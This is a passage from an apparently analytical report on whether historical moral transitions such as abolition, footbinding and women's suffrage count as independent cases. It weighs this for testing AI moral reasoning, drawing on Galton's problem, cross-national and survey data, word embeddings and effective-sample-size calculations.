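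Elsewhere the pressure was mostly diplomatic. At the urging of British diplomats, the Ottoman Empire closed the public slave market in Istanbul in the 1840s and banned most of the African slave trade in 1857. King Chulalongkorn dismantled slavery in Siam, now Thailand, between 1874 and 1905. Siam was never colonised, but it bordered British and French territory, and he wanted both powers to regard it as civilised. He also had a domestic reason, since freeing the nobles' bondsmen weakened the nobles.

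Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or British force holds up fairly well for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but it is too strong for the eighteenth. Vermont's constitution outlawed slavery in 1777, ten years before the London campaign began, and France abolished it in 1794 after a revolt in its richest colony. Still, the northern American states shared the Quaker network with Britain, and Denmark, which in 1792 became the first European state to decide to end its slave trade, did so partly because its ministers expected Britain to do the same.

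A developer should therefore be wary of counting the Ottoman Empire and Siam as further societies that considered slavery and rejected it. The case for counting Brazil is stronger, because by the 1880s it had a large abolitionist movement of its own.

Brown told 80,000 Hours that western Europeans came to see themselves as the people who had ended slavery, and used this as an "alibi" for colonising Africa. Abolition may therefore have made people slower to recognise that colonial rule was also wrong.

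### Candidates for independence

If people can reach the same verdicts separately, the best evidence should come from societies that had little contact with European reformers.

**Human sacrifice.** Kings of the Shang dynasty in China sacrificed thousands of captives before about 1050 BC. The practice then declined. A poem in the *Book of Songs* mourns three men who died with a duke of Qin in 621 BC, and a later ruler of Qin banned such deaths in 384 BC. Early Ming emperors, however, revived the killing of concubines at imperial funerals. The Roman Senate banned human sacrifice in 97 BC. In Hawaii, Kamehameha II abolished the old religious system, including human sacrifice, in 1819, a few months before the first missionaries landed, though European ships had been calling for forty years. China and Rome, at least, look like separate changes. Hardly anything survives from the people who defended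 the practice.

**Footbinding.** In the thirteenth century, the scholar Che Ruoshui complained that footbinding made small girls suffer terribly when they had done nothing to deserve it. The Manchu emperors tried to ban the practice in the seventeenth century and gave up. In the 1820s the novelist Li Ruzhen imagined a country where men had to have their feet bound. Chinese arguments against footbinding were therefore already old when a missionary founded the first society against it in about 1874. But most families kept binding their daughters' feet until missionaries took up the cause, followed by Chinese nationalists who worried about how the country looked abroad.

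In AD 9 the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the slave trade, complaining that dealers kept people in pens like cattle, contrary to the Confucian teaching that human beings are the noblest of creatures. His argument was similar to that of British abolitionists, but he withdrew the ban far too soon for it to count as a moral transition.

**Ashoka**, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, put up inscriptions in which he regretted the deaths in one of his conquests, restricted the killing of animals and urged respect for all sects. He kept the death penalty, and he told his subjects to treat their slaves properly but did not tell them to free anyone. The inscriptions give only his side. His empire collapsed about fifty years after he died.

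**Haiti.** Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, rose in 1791 and forced French officials to concede emancipation two years later. They did not need Quakers or philosophers to persuade them that slavery was wrong. But the revolution in France had divided the colony's rulers, and some rebel leaders used its language of rights. The case also fits the definition of a moral transition badly, because what most people in the colony thought about slavery may hardly have changed. Nearly nine in ten of them were slaves, and there is no reason to think that most slaves had ever accepted their enslavement.

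Apart from the end of human sacrifice, then, independent critics are much easier to find than independent transitions. The critics are still useful for testing AI, because a model placed in the past only has to judge the arguments, not change a society. Che Ruoshui and Wang Mang's edict suggest that people could find some of the right arguments without help from Europe.

### Copying, common causes and discovery

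Moral transitions can agree for different reasons, just as students can give the same exam answer because they copied, had the same teacher or each worked it out alone. In *common descent*, campaigners or governments carry a verdict from one place or issue to the next, as Britain did with abolition of the slave trade. In *common cause*, a change such as growing wealth or literacy pushes several societies in the same direction, even if none copies another. In *separate discovery*, people in different places recognise the same moral truth for themselves.

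Huemer thinks the long trend toward liberal values is evidence of discovery. By "liberal" he means an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. The trend doesn't look like a random walk to him, because the changes fit together, have run the same way for centuries and have reached nearly every society. He argues that if each change had a separate cause, it would be a coincidence that they happened together. For example, if slavery declined because industrial economies had less use for slaves, then some other cause happened to make votes for women popular at the same time, and yet another made torture unattractive.

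His own explanation starts with people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours. They notice an error in their society's morals but rarely see the whole truth, because it is hard to think far outside one's culture. John Locke argued in 1689 that states should tolerate other religions, but he still refused to tolerate atheists. Once Locke's position had become normal, someone else could argue for tolerating atheists too. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate in this way, and slavery is unjust, abolition was likely sooner or later.

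Each generation of reformers starts from the changes the previous one achieved, so later moral changes are not independent of earlier ones, even if Huemer is right about moral truth.

Hopster replies in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that a coincidence needs explaining only to the extent that the things that coincide are independent, and most of these changes are not. Opponents of slavery and opponents of racism shared a target, and movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together at the United Nations, after a war that many of them had fought in. Hopster concedes that borrowing explains why the changes share a direction but not why they took this one. He explains that partly by people's wish to be consistent. For example, someone who condemns dog fighting but eats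 factory-farmed meat can come under pressure to name a difference between the two. He admits that consistency isn't a full explanation, because a person can also become consistent by caring about fewer creatures.

Cofnas (2019) gives a different reply in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*. He argues that most people in an unequal society dislike being abused and push for better treatment when they can, and that people empathise more easily as societies become safer and richer. In his view, neither self-interest nor empathy has to track moral truth, yet both would push many societies in a liberal direction. The book *Moral Teleology* likewise credits cultural evolution and rejects the realist explanation. Cofnas's account works best where the victims could organise, as women and colonised peoples did. Animals can't organise, so in their case the account has to rely on empathy.

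If Cofnas is right, wealth is one of the common causes. Brown doubts this. When 80,000 Hours suggested to him that people adopt more liberal values as they get richer, he answered that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and that rich countries later used their power to build empires. These examples show that wealth isn't enough to make people liberal, but it could still contribute. They also have little bearing on literacy, without which the pamphlets and petitions of the 1780s would have had few readers.

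The links between the cases favour Hopster's explanation of the coincidence over Huemer's. They don't refute Huemer, since true ideas also spread by copying. Nearly everyone who believes in germs, for example, got the idea from somebody else. Huemer's case would be stronger if a good number of societies had reached liberal conclusions without outside influence, but the record contains very few. The same shortage would affect the survey of cultures that Schwitzgebel proposes. If most countries follow a few powerful ones, random drift in Britain or the United States could look like a worldwide trend.

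If Huemer is right, AI developers have more reason to trust the later verdicts. But the rejection of slavery, torture and the exclusion of women would then all illustrate the same principle of equal respect, so an AI would learn fewer separate lessons from them than there are cases.

### Was abolition an accident?

Many later campaigns drew on antislavery, so it matters how easily antislavery could have failed. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, traces the modern debate to the historian Eric Williams, who argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies had become less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. Later research, above all Seymour Drescher's book *Econocide* (1977), undermined the claim about profits. British slavery was thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. In 1833 the government had to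 promise slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, to get abolition passed.

Brown told 80,000 Hours that the abolitions of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given how the world stood in the eighteenth. He knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. He attributes the change to the American Revolution, when colonists and Britons blamed each other for slavery and turned a subject both had preferred to avoid into a political weapon. He thinks that without that quarrel, politicians in London would not have dared to provoke the slaveholders of North America and the Caribbean. He was more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, where he declined to call the worldwide consensus against slavery unlikely and denied only that it was a natural part of modernisation.

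The philosopher William MacAskill relies heavily on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the unusual moment after Britain lost America, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made. On either view, things could have gone differently.

Other historians are less sure. David Eltis argues that the spread of liberal ideas in north-western Europe made abolition very likely. Nigel Pleasants, whom Hopster cites, argues that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. Independent antislavery campaigns in several countries would support Eltis, because they would suggest a cause wider than one group of activists. The closest case is France, where Montesquieu and Condorcet condemned slavery without British help, but the organised campaign followed London's example.

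Drescher's figures are good evidence that slavery wasn't already dying, but much weaker evidence that it would have survived, because a profitable institution can still lose a political fight. The timing of abolition probably depended on events that might not have happened. Whether slavery would have ended eventually is an open question, and Brown himself says that nobody can prove it either way.

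None of this makes the verdict on slavery less correct, but it does affect what developers can reasonably ask of a model placed in 1750. A model that reasoned well might answer that slavery was wrong and would probably continue, so developers should ask it to judge the practice, not to forecast its end. The judgement may also have been easier to reach than the date of abolition suggests. Brown thinks many people in the eighteenth century already sensed that slavery was wrong and found reasons not to act. They lacked a movement. Later campaigns borrowed methods from antislavery, such as mass petitions and boycotts. If two cases share only methods, they are more independent as moral judgements than as political events.

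### One lineage or twelve

The number of lineages depends on how strong a link must be to count. The strict test of independence puts two cases in the same lineage if any documented chain of people, texts, organisations or coercion connects them. By this test, all 20 usable candidates form a single lineage. Calvin connects heresy with lending at interest, and Bentham connects lending with animals, hanging and dissection. Wilberforce condemned duelling as well as the slave trade. Even Alexander Radishchev, who attacked Russian serfdom in 1790, had read the French critics of colonial slavery. But educated people read one another's books, so a determined historian can link almost any two reforms, and some of these links, such as Calvin's, may mean little.

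Under the generous reading, two cases count as separate unless the earlier change, or a campaign common to both, probably contributed a good deal to the later one. This gives twelve lineages. The grouping is this reference's own, and historians would no doubt group some of the cases differently.

| Lineage | Cases | Why they stand together or apart |
|---|---|---|
| Religious toleration | Execution of heretics | The argument began in the 1550s, long before the other campaigns |
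| Lending at interest | Lending at interest | Theology followed commerce, with little organised campaigning |
| Criminal justice | Witch trials, judicial torture, hanging for lesser crimes, death penalty for murder | Jurists built on Thomasius, Beccaria and one another |
| Abolition and its offshoots | Slavery, cruelty to animals, widow burning, child labour, exclusion of women from voting | The campaigns shared leaders, societies and methods |
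| Duelling | Duelling | Ideas of honour changed within the upper class |
| Dissection | Dissection | Medical schools needed bodies |
| Serfdom | Serfdom | The tsar acted after defeat in the Crimean War |
| Footbinding | Footbinding | Chinese critics and nationalists had their own reasons |
| Race and empire | Colonial rule, legal racial segregation | Gandhi campaigned in South Africa and India, and American civil rights leaders studied his methods |
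| Homosexuality | Criminalisation of homosexuality | Reformers argued mainly about privacy and the limits of the law |
| Beating of children | Beating of children | The Swedish debate turned on child welfare and psychology |
| Medical paternalism | Medical paternalism | Lawsuits and research scandals drove much of the change |

Twelve independent lineages is close to the most the evidence supports. Opponents of segregation and empire inherited a good deal from the abolitionists, and the lawyers who argued for legalising homosexuality drew on the tradition that had reformed the criminal law. Voltaire campaigned against both religious persecution and judicial torture. If those three connections are strong enough to merge the lineages, the count falls to nine.

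Only one of the twelve transitions, the end of footbinding, happened mainly outside Europe and its empires. The end of human sacrifice in ancient China and in Rome would add two cases that are more clearly independent than any in the table, but no written debate about either survives for a model to train on.

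## Cross-national, survey and text data on moral change

Twelve lineages are a small sample, but an AI developer could get hundreds or thousands of entries by counting smaller units, such as countries, survey questions or words. Women have won the vote in well over a hundred countries. Interviewers have asked Americans many of the same moral questions since the 1970s, and a computer can track the moral tone of thousands of words through two centuries of books. However, many of these entries may repeat one another, a problem anthropologists ran into in the 1880s.

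### Galton's problem

The anthropologist Edward Tylor, in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), compared the marriage customs of about 350 peoples. He counted how often two customs occurred in the same society and compared the count with what chance would produce. In 53 of the peoples, for example, a husband and his wife's relatives avoided each other, sometimes never speaking. In a little over thirty, people named a parent after the child, as when the Bechuana of southern Africa called one missionary "father of Mary". The two customs occurred together in fourteen peoples, where chance might have produced four. Tylor thought such figures could be used to find causes that operate in all of humanity.

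The statistician Francis Galton heard Tylor present the paper and objected that the peoples might not be separate cases. Two societies can share a custom because one borrowed it from the other, or because both inherited it from the same ancestors.

Suppose that ten of Tylor's fourteen peoples were branches of one older people that already had both customs. Those ten should then count as one case, so the customs would coincide five times, compared with about three expected by chance. A gap of that size would occur by chance more than one time in ten, while the original gap, fourteen against four, would almost never occur by chance. The strength of Tylor's evidence therefore depended on facts about ancestry and borrowing that his tables did not contain.

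Social scientists now call this Galton's problem. Anthropologists tried to reduce it by compiling the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 societies that leaves out closely related societies. But a smaller sample makes real relationships harder to detect, and the 186 societies still have some links to one another. A developer who kept only one country from each lineage of moral transitions would face the same trade-off with far fewer cases.

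### Nations as observations

Most comparative research today uses nations instead of tribes, and few researchers deal with Galton's problem. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 100 highly cited papers, half on economic development and half on cultural values. They found that 42 per cent of the development papers and 8 per cent of the values papers included at least one analysis that allowed for links between nations. Of the 4,308 analyses in these papers, they estimate that only 5 per cent of those on development and 1 per cent of those on values allowed for such links.

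This would matter little if nations were only loosely connected. Claessens and colleagues estimated how well geography and shared ancestry predict differences between nations on eight common measures, including income, inequality and individualism. They judged ancestry by how closely related the nations' languages are. Together, the two factors often accounted for more than half of the variation between nations.

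They then simulated data for 236 nations in which two traits had no effect on each other, but nations that were close together or had related languages tended to resemble each other. A sound method should wrongly report a relationship in about 5 per cent of such data sets. Ordinary regression did so in up to 77 per cent when neighbours strongly resembled each other, and in up to 36 per cent when the resemblance followed shared ancestry. If one region happens to have many bicycles and many Protestants, a dozen neighbouring countries can look like a dozen separate confirmations that cycling and Protestantism are related.

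Finally, the researchers re-ran twelve published analyses, six on development and six on values, after checking that they could reproduce the original results. The relationships tended to weaken, some by as much as half. In six of the twelve analyses, four on development and two on values, the new estimate was compatible with no relationship.

These results don't refute the twelve papers, because Claessens and colleagues re-ran only the first and usually simplest analysis in each. They recommend statistical models that let closer nations resemble each other more, but Wolfer and Koplenig argue in *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models* that the way the simulation was set up made these models look better than they are. In *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, Claessens and colleagues reply that the usual methods fail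 whether or not anyone has a better one. That seems right, and the failure of the usual methods is what matters for this report.

The recommended models, which account for distance and language, would also miss much of what connects moral transitions. They would treat Britain and Siam as practically unconnected because the two are far apart and their main languages are unrelated, yet the king of Siam dismantled slavery partly with British opinion in mind. Claessens and colleagues acknowledge that they left out colonial history and modern flows of people and information.

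If an AI developer wants a model to learn which features of a practice lead societies to reject it, connections between countries will produce the same kind of false positives, making accidental features look important. If the developer only wants verdicts on practices, another country usually adds the same question with the same answer, though it may add different texts. Brazilian newspapers of the 1880s argued about slavery in their own way, and a model that handles both the British and the Brazilian debate has passed a slightly harder test than one that handles only the British.

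### The spread of votes for women

Women's suffrage is the best case for counting by country, because nearly every country has a date for it. In *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997) studied when women gained the vote in 133 countries between 1890 and 1990, and how far domestic conditions or international links explained the timing. They found that the influence of national politics and organisations declined over the twentieth century, while that of international links grew. They conclude that votes for women came to be taken for granted as part of being a nation.

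The early cases are therefore more informative than the later ones, but they aren't independent either. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to give women the vote. Its campaigners worked largely through the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which a travelling American had brought there in 1885.

The essay *Women & the Vote* sorts the countries by how the change came about:

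- In 28 per cent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed it.
- In 15 per cent, it was part of a reform that gave all citizens the vote.
- In 44 per cent, it came gradually, after some men already had the vote.
- The other cases, about 14 per cent, are mixed, and often followed a return to democracy.

If the same shares held for the 133 countries, about 37 would drop out because a conqueror imposed women's suffrage without having to persuade anyone there. The gradual group, about 59 countries, looks more promising, but *Women & the Vote* attributes these reforms largely to electoral calculation. Politicians in close contests supported suffrage when they expected women to vote for their party. The suffrage movement helped by supplying information about women's preferences and a network that could mobilise women voters. Moral argument may still have mattered, since politicians could only hope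 for women's votes once the idea of women voting no longer seemed absurd. But because electoral calculation affected when reforms passed, the date of a suffrage law can be a poor guide to when people changed their minds.

Even if all 133 countries were independent, they would teach a model little about judging suffrage. The later verdict is the same in practically every country that holds elections, so a model that always answers "women should have the vote" scores close to 100 per cent without any information about the country. A developer could get more varied answers by asking which countries would change the law before 1930, but the model would then be forecasting politics, and judging suffrage to be just everywhere would not help it do that.

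### Missing records and moralising gods

Historians have also built databases that cover thousands of years. The largest is probably Seshat, which records the features of past societies in a common format so that researchers can compare them. It might be an obvious place to look for moral transitions before 1700. The best-known dispute about it is over whether belief in gods that punish wrongdoing helped large societies to form or came afterwards.

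Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, used Seshat records for 414 societies in 30 regions and concluded that moralising gods appeared only after a society had grown to around a million people. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 61 per cent of the entries on moralising gods in the same records were missing, mostly for smaller populations, and that Whitehouse and colleagues had treated these unknowns as absences.

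For example, people in an imaginary region believe in a punishing god from 500 BC, but nobody there writes anything down until AD 300, when the population has just passed a million. The correct entry for the first eight centuries is "unknown". If a researcher changes it to "absent", belief in the god appears to begin in AD 300, after the society became large, and the region supports the 2019 conclusion. Since writing usually comes with large states, the error would bias many regions in the same direction. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reports that the result reversed when Beheim and colleagues either used only the observed entries or filled the gaps by standard statistical methods.

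The original researchers retracted their article in July 2021 but stood by its conclusion. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, their later corrected and extended version, reports that fixing the errors does not significantly change the main findings. Retraction Watch (2021) was less favourable, writing that the correction had "diluted the strength of their conclusions". The dispute remains unresolved, because the 2019 analysis was wrong to treat unknown as absent but a better analysis could still reach the same answer.

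Part of the disagreement is Galton's problem again. In *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, one of the original researchers objected that the critics had mishandled gods that spread by conquest or diffusion from societies that were already complex. If an empire conquers a small society and brings its religion, the small society seems to have had a moralising god before it became complex, even though the god came from a complex society. Beheim and colleagues did look at the regions where moralising gods were not first recorded through conquest by a larger empire or through missionaries, but this left only six regions from a data set of 414 societies.

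A database of moral transitions would need the same two decisions about every entry. If Aristotle had not mentioned the Greek critics of slavery, a researcher might easily have entered "no opposition to slavery" for Athens. No such account survives for most ancient societies, so nobody can tell whether they had no critics or had critics who left no trace. A model trained on entries of "no opposition" could learn that small or ancient societies accepted whatever their rulers did, even though they may have had critics who wrote nothing or whose writing nobody copied.

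### Survey questions in the United States

Surveys avoid the problem of lost records. Interviewers for the General Social Survey have asked representative samples of American adults about their moral and political opinions since 1972, often in the same words. For these questions, researchers know what most people thought before opinions changed.

*The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, 2019) used several dozen of these questions, with answers spanning 44 years, to test a theory of why opinion changes. According to the theory, liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives respond to those and also to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Arguments about harm and fairness can therefore persuade both groups, while the other arguments mostly persuade conservatives. So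 the position with the better arguments about harm and fairness should gain support over time, and the bigger its advantage, the faster it should gain.

The researchers asked people which kinds of argument applied to each position, then compared the answers with the opinion trends. The predictions fitted the trends well, and positions with stronger arguments from harm and fairness gained ground among both liberals and conservatives. Attitudes to homosexuality, where one side has most of these arguments, changed especially fast. In the early 1970s about seven in ten Americans in the survey said that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong, and by 2018 about a third did.

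The questions are much less useful as a source of independent cases. They all come from one country over one half-century, and many belong to groups of closely related questions. The survey has long asked about abortion in seven circumstances. It also asks whether atheists, communists, racists and members of other unpopular groups should be allowed to make a speech, teach in a college or have a book in the public library. Someone who starts to value free speech more may change a dozen answers at once.

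Few of the questions record a moral transition in the sense used here, either. A move from 55 to 60 per cent is only a change of opinion. A developer who wanted transitions would keep the questions about homosexuality, and perhaps those about marijuana use and some about race and women's roles. Most of these already belong to lineages in the table of twelve.

American opinion has tended to move in a liberal direction, so a rule that always predicts a liberal shift will be right more often than not. If answers to 50 out of 60 survey questions moved that way, the rule would score 83 per cent, and a model could do better only on the other ten. Well-known exceptions include adultery, which Americans became somewhat more likely to call always wrong, and abortion, on which views hardly moved for decades. Willingness to let racists speak in public has also not risen as it has for atheists and homosexuals.

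The theory of Strimling and colleagues explains these exceptions better. Adultery hurts the betrayed spouse, racist speech hurts its targets, and both sides of the abortion debate can point to someone who is harmed. A model that based its predictions on who is harmed and who is treated unfairly would thus beat one that always predicted a liberal shift, and it would be closer to moral reasoning. But if harm and unfairness explain most of the trends, the dozens of survey items all illustrate one principle. They are good evidence that the principle predicts American opinion, but they give a model very little practice with anything else.

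In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change from 2018 to 2020 and beyond* (2022), Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson used their theory to forecast changes that had not been part of the original test. Forecasts are a stricter test than explanations of past trends, because nobody can adjust the theory to fit results that do not exist yet. But two years is a short time in which to detect moral change with a survey. If true support for a position rises from 50 to 51 per cent and each survey asks 1,500 people, the difference between the two surveys has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so they would show a rise only about 70 per cent of the time. The pandemic made this comparison even less reliable, because the survey had to replace most of its face-to-face interviews with web questionnaires, and people may give different answers when no interviewer is present.

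The noise matters much less when surveys are ten or twenty years apart. But the developer then has to wait that long for new results or use results from past decades, which a modern language model has probably read about.

### Values that move apart

Other countries do not appear to have all repeated the American trend. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that national values had on the whole moved further apart. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Over the same period, countries near each other became more similar in their values relative to countries far away.

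Countries can diverge while moving in the same direction. Suppose acceptance of homosexuality rises from 40 to 90 per cent in one country and from 20 to 30 per cent in another. The gap grows from 20 points to 60, yet a rule that always predicts more tolerance gets both countries right. If acceptance in the second country instead falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the gap grows even more, and the rule gets only the first country right. The widening gap therefore doesn't show how many countries moved the same way, so a developer would have to check each country's trend on each question to know how well the rule does.

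The difference matters for labels as well as for counting. Sweden and Uganda have both had long public arguments about homosexuality, and in 2023 Uganda's parliament passed a law that includes the death penalty for some homosexual acts. A developer who wants a model to predict "the later verdict" on homosexuality has to specify whose verdict. Most readers of this literature would agree with a developer who said that Sweden is right, but the label would then come from the developer's own moral judgement, and the survey would only have helped to find people who share it.

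The regional pattern raises Galton's problem again. If neighbouring countries are growing more alike, each new survey of a region adds less independent evidence than the one before, even where the values of different regions are diverging. That divergence is useful for testing, because a model that has learned only "people become more tolerant" should make visible mistakes in some of these countries, whereas its predictions would look accurate on a list of Western reforms.

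### The moral tone of words

Books offer far more data than surveys and go back further. The usual method relies on *word embeddings*, in which a program assigns each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so researchers can measure whether "slavery" was closer to morally positive or morally negative words in the books of a given decade.

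*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) tracked the moral sentiment of words in English books from 1800 to 1999. The researchers' program started from lists of words that psychologists had sorted by moral meaning. When the researchers hid one of these words at a time, the program correctly labelled it as positive or negative 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its results for famous examples look sensible. "Slavery" began the nineteenth century near the border between virtue and vice and moved steadily toward vice, with a drop around the American Civil War. "Democracy", which many writers around 1800 associated with subversion, moved toward virtue.

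The researchers then took the 10,000 most frequent nouns, fitted a straight line to each word's moral score over the twenty decades, and dropped words with little moral relevance. The nouns whose scores rose most included "wage", "innovation", "help" and "democracy". "Propaganda" fell most, and the ten steepest falls also included "humiliation", "candour", "seriousness" and "cheerfulness".

Hardly anyone has come to condemn cheerfulness. The program detected that the word now appears near different words, which can happen because writers use it in different kinds of sentence or book. "Propaganda" did become a bad word, mainly around the First World War, but earlier it had often referred to the spreading of religious doctrine, so much of the change is in what the word means. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record to check these lists against. A rule that always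 predicted a rise would score exactly 50 per cent on the twenty words that rose or fell most steeply, but only because the researchers listed ten that rose and ten that fell.

A version of Galton's problem also affects the time series. Fitting a line to twenty decades treats them as independent observations, but writers in the 1850s learned much of their language from books of the 1840s. A word whose moral tone drifted at random would therefore often appear to have a statistically significant trend.

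*Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) examined 84 words in six groups of fourteen: family members, allies and associates, marginalised people, outsiders, animals, and the natural environment. For each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, it measured whether each word was closer to words such as "care" and "sympathy" or to words such as "neglect" and "indifference".

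Concern rose on average, with a standardised slope of 0.12 (standard error 0.03). The rise was larger for marginalised people (a group that includes "woman", "Jew" and "pauper") than for family and allies. By the end, writers used the language of concern about as much for marginalised people as for allies. The average rise remained when the researchers left out the marginalised group, and when they allowed for a general increase in positive language. A smaller set of words showed much the same trend in fiction and in a separate collection of American texts. Leach and colleagues call the upward trends "generally quite modest", and smaller than the standing differences between the groups.

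The standard error of 0.03, multiplied by the square root of the number of words (84), implies that the individual trends have a standard deviation of about 0.28. If the trends follow a bell curve around the average of 0.12, about two-thirds of the words rose and one-third fell. A rule that always predicted growing concern would then be right about two times in three, noticeably less often than the same kind of rule would be on women's suffrage.

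That leaves more room for a model to do better than the rule, but it is unclear what the model would learn. The list of concern words includes "concerning" and "concerned", which writers often use without sympathy, as in "a report concerning the Indians". A rise for "shark" or "reef" does not correspond to any question that people argued about and settled. The 84 trends also come from the same collection of English books, so a general change in how authors wrote about feelings would raise many of them together. The researchers found no sign that the words with the least concern gained more than those with the most, and this result is what one would expect if much of the change was shared across the words.

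Measures like these are more useful for checking cases than for adding new ones. Where there are no polls, a word score can at least suggest how respectable slavery or moneylending was in print in a given decade, and when that began to change.

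## What a small, dependent sample can support in theory

When each new case partly repeats earlier ones, 100 cases may give a developer little more information than 20. Statisticians express this as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would provide as much information as the dependent ones.

### Effective sample size

Suppose a developer tests a method of moral reasoning on n cases and gives it 1 for each right verdict and 0 for each wrong one. The average score is an estimate of how often the method is right in general. If the cases are independent, the variance of that average (how much it would jump around from one set of cases to another) is v/n, where v is the variance of a single score. If every pair of scores has the same correlation r, the variance grows to

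(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

because each score now moves together with the n − 1 others. Fewer independent cases would give the same variance, namely

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, 20 cases are equivalent to 20/6.7, or 3.0, independent ones, and 100 cases are equivalent to 100/30.7, or 3.3. The result never exceeds 1/r, however large n is. All the correlations in this section are illustrative, since there are no measured values for moral transitions.

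| Correlation r | 5 cases | 20 cases | 100 cases | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Assuming the same correlation for every pair is crude, because cases in different lineages should have less in common than cases in the same one. Suppose 20 cases fall into four lineages of five, with r = 0.6 within each lineage and zero between them. Each lineage then counts as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent cases, and the four together count as 5.9. That is nearly twice the 3.0 above, even though the correlation within a lineage is twice as strong, because 150 of the 190 pairs are now uncorrelated. The ceiling also rises, to 4/0.6, or 6.7.

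Medical researchers face this limit when they assign a treatment to whole groups of patients. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial that aimed to raise breastfeeding rates from 40 to 50 per cent. The region had only 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each arm. If the correlation between women under the same team was 0.07, the trial could not reliably detect a rise of less than 12 percentage points, no matter how many women each team recruited.

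The 20 usable moral transitions fall into about twelve lineages on a generous reading, with five cases in one, four in another, two in a third and one in each of the other nine. If the correlation is 0.6 within lineages and zero between them, the 20 cases are equivalent to 9.9 independent cases when the developer weights every case equally, and to about 13 when cases from the larger lineages get less weight. But a correlation of only 0.1 between lineages would reduce the 9.9 to 5.3.

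Biologists have the same problem with related species. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, calculated how much information a family tree of 25 living plant species gives about the flower size of their common ancestor. It gave only as much as 5.54 independent species would. For a tree of 49 mammals, the figure was 6.11. About 15 species from either tree would have given almost as much information as the full set, provided they came from branches that split off early. Ané notes that human cultures and languages have similar family trees. A developer would therefore learn far more from one case in a new lineage than from several in an old one. On the assumptions above, and with the best weights, a thirteenth lineage would add one full independent case, while ten more reforms by Buxton's circle would add about a tenth of one.

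### What the correlation has to describe

In the formula, r measures whether getting one case right makes the method more likely to get another right than its overall accuracy would suggest. It therefore can't be estimated from history alone, for example from how close together two reforms came or how many leaders they shared.

Suppose a method gets 70 per cent of cases right, and let r be the correlation between its results on any two cases. If r = 0, its chance of getting animal cruelty right is 70 per cent whether or not it got slavery right. If r = 0.3, the chance is 79 per cent if it got slavery right and 49 per cent if it didn't.

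Historical links between cases are only a rough guide to whether a method's results on them will be correlated. The campaigns against footbinding in China and against beating children in Sweden had little to do with each other, but a method that condemns whatever hurts children will get both right for the same reason. Calvin wrote about both punishing heretics and lending at interest, but a rule against cruel punishments settles only the first question. The correlation can also differ between methods. A method that applies a single principle everywhere will tend to be right or wrong about whole groups of cases at once, while one that examines the particular arguments in each case may make more scattered errors.

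Ordinary tests of language models show how large the effect can be. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The uncertainty in the scores of Anthropic's models was 1.88 times the estimate that treats all 2,500 questions as independent, so the questions gave only about as much information as 700 independent ones. Asking about the same practice in ten countries is similar to asking the same problem in ten languages. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the uncertainty was three times the estimate that assumes independence.

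Developers could estimate r for moral cases in the same way, by comparing a method's scores within and between lineages. But only three lineages contain more than one case, so the estimate would be close to worthless.

### What a perfect score can show

If a method's true error rate is e, its chance of getting all n independent cases right is (1 − e)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of e that makes this chance 5 per cent. After five cases without a mistake the limit is 45 per cent, and after 20 it is 14 per cent. Lowering the limit below 5 per cent would take 59 cases without a mistake, and lowering it below 1 per cent would take 299.

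The limit of 45 per cent can also apply to 20 cases. If the cases belong to five lineages, and the method always gets either every case in a lineage right or every case wrong, then 20 right answers provide only as much evidence as five independent ones.

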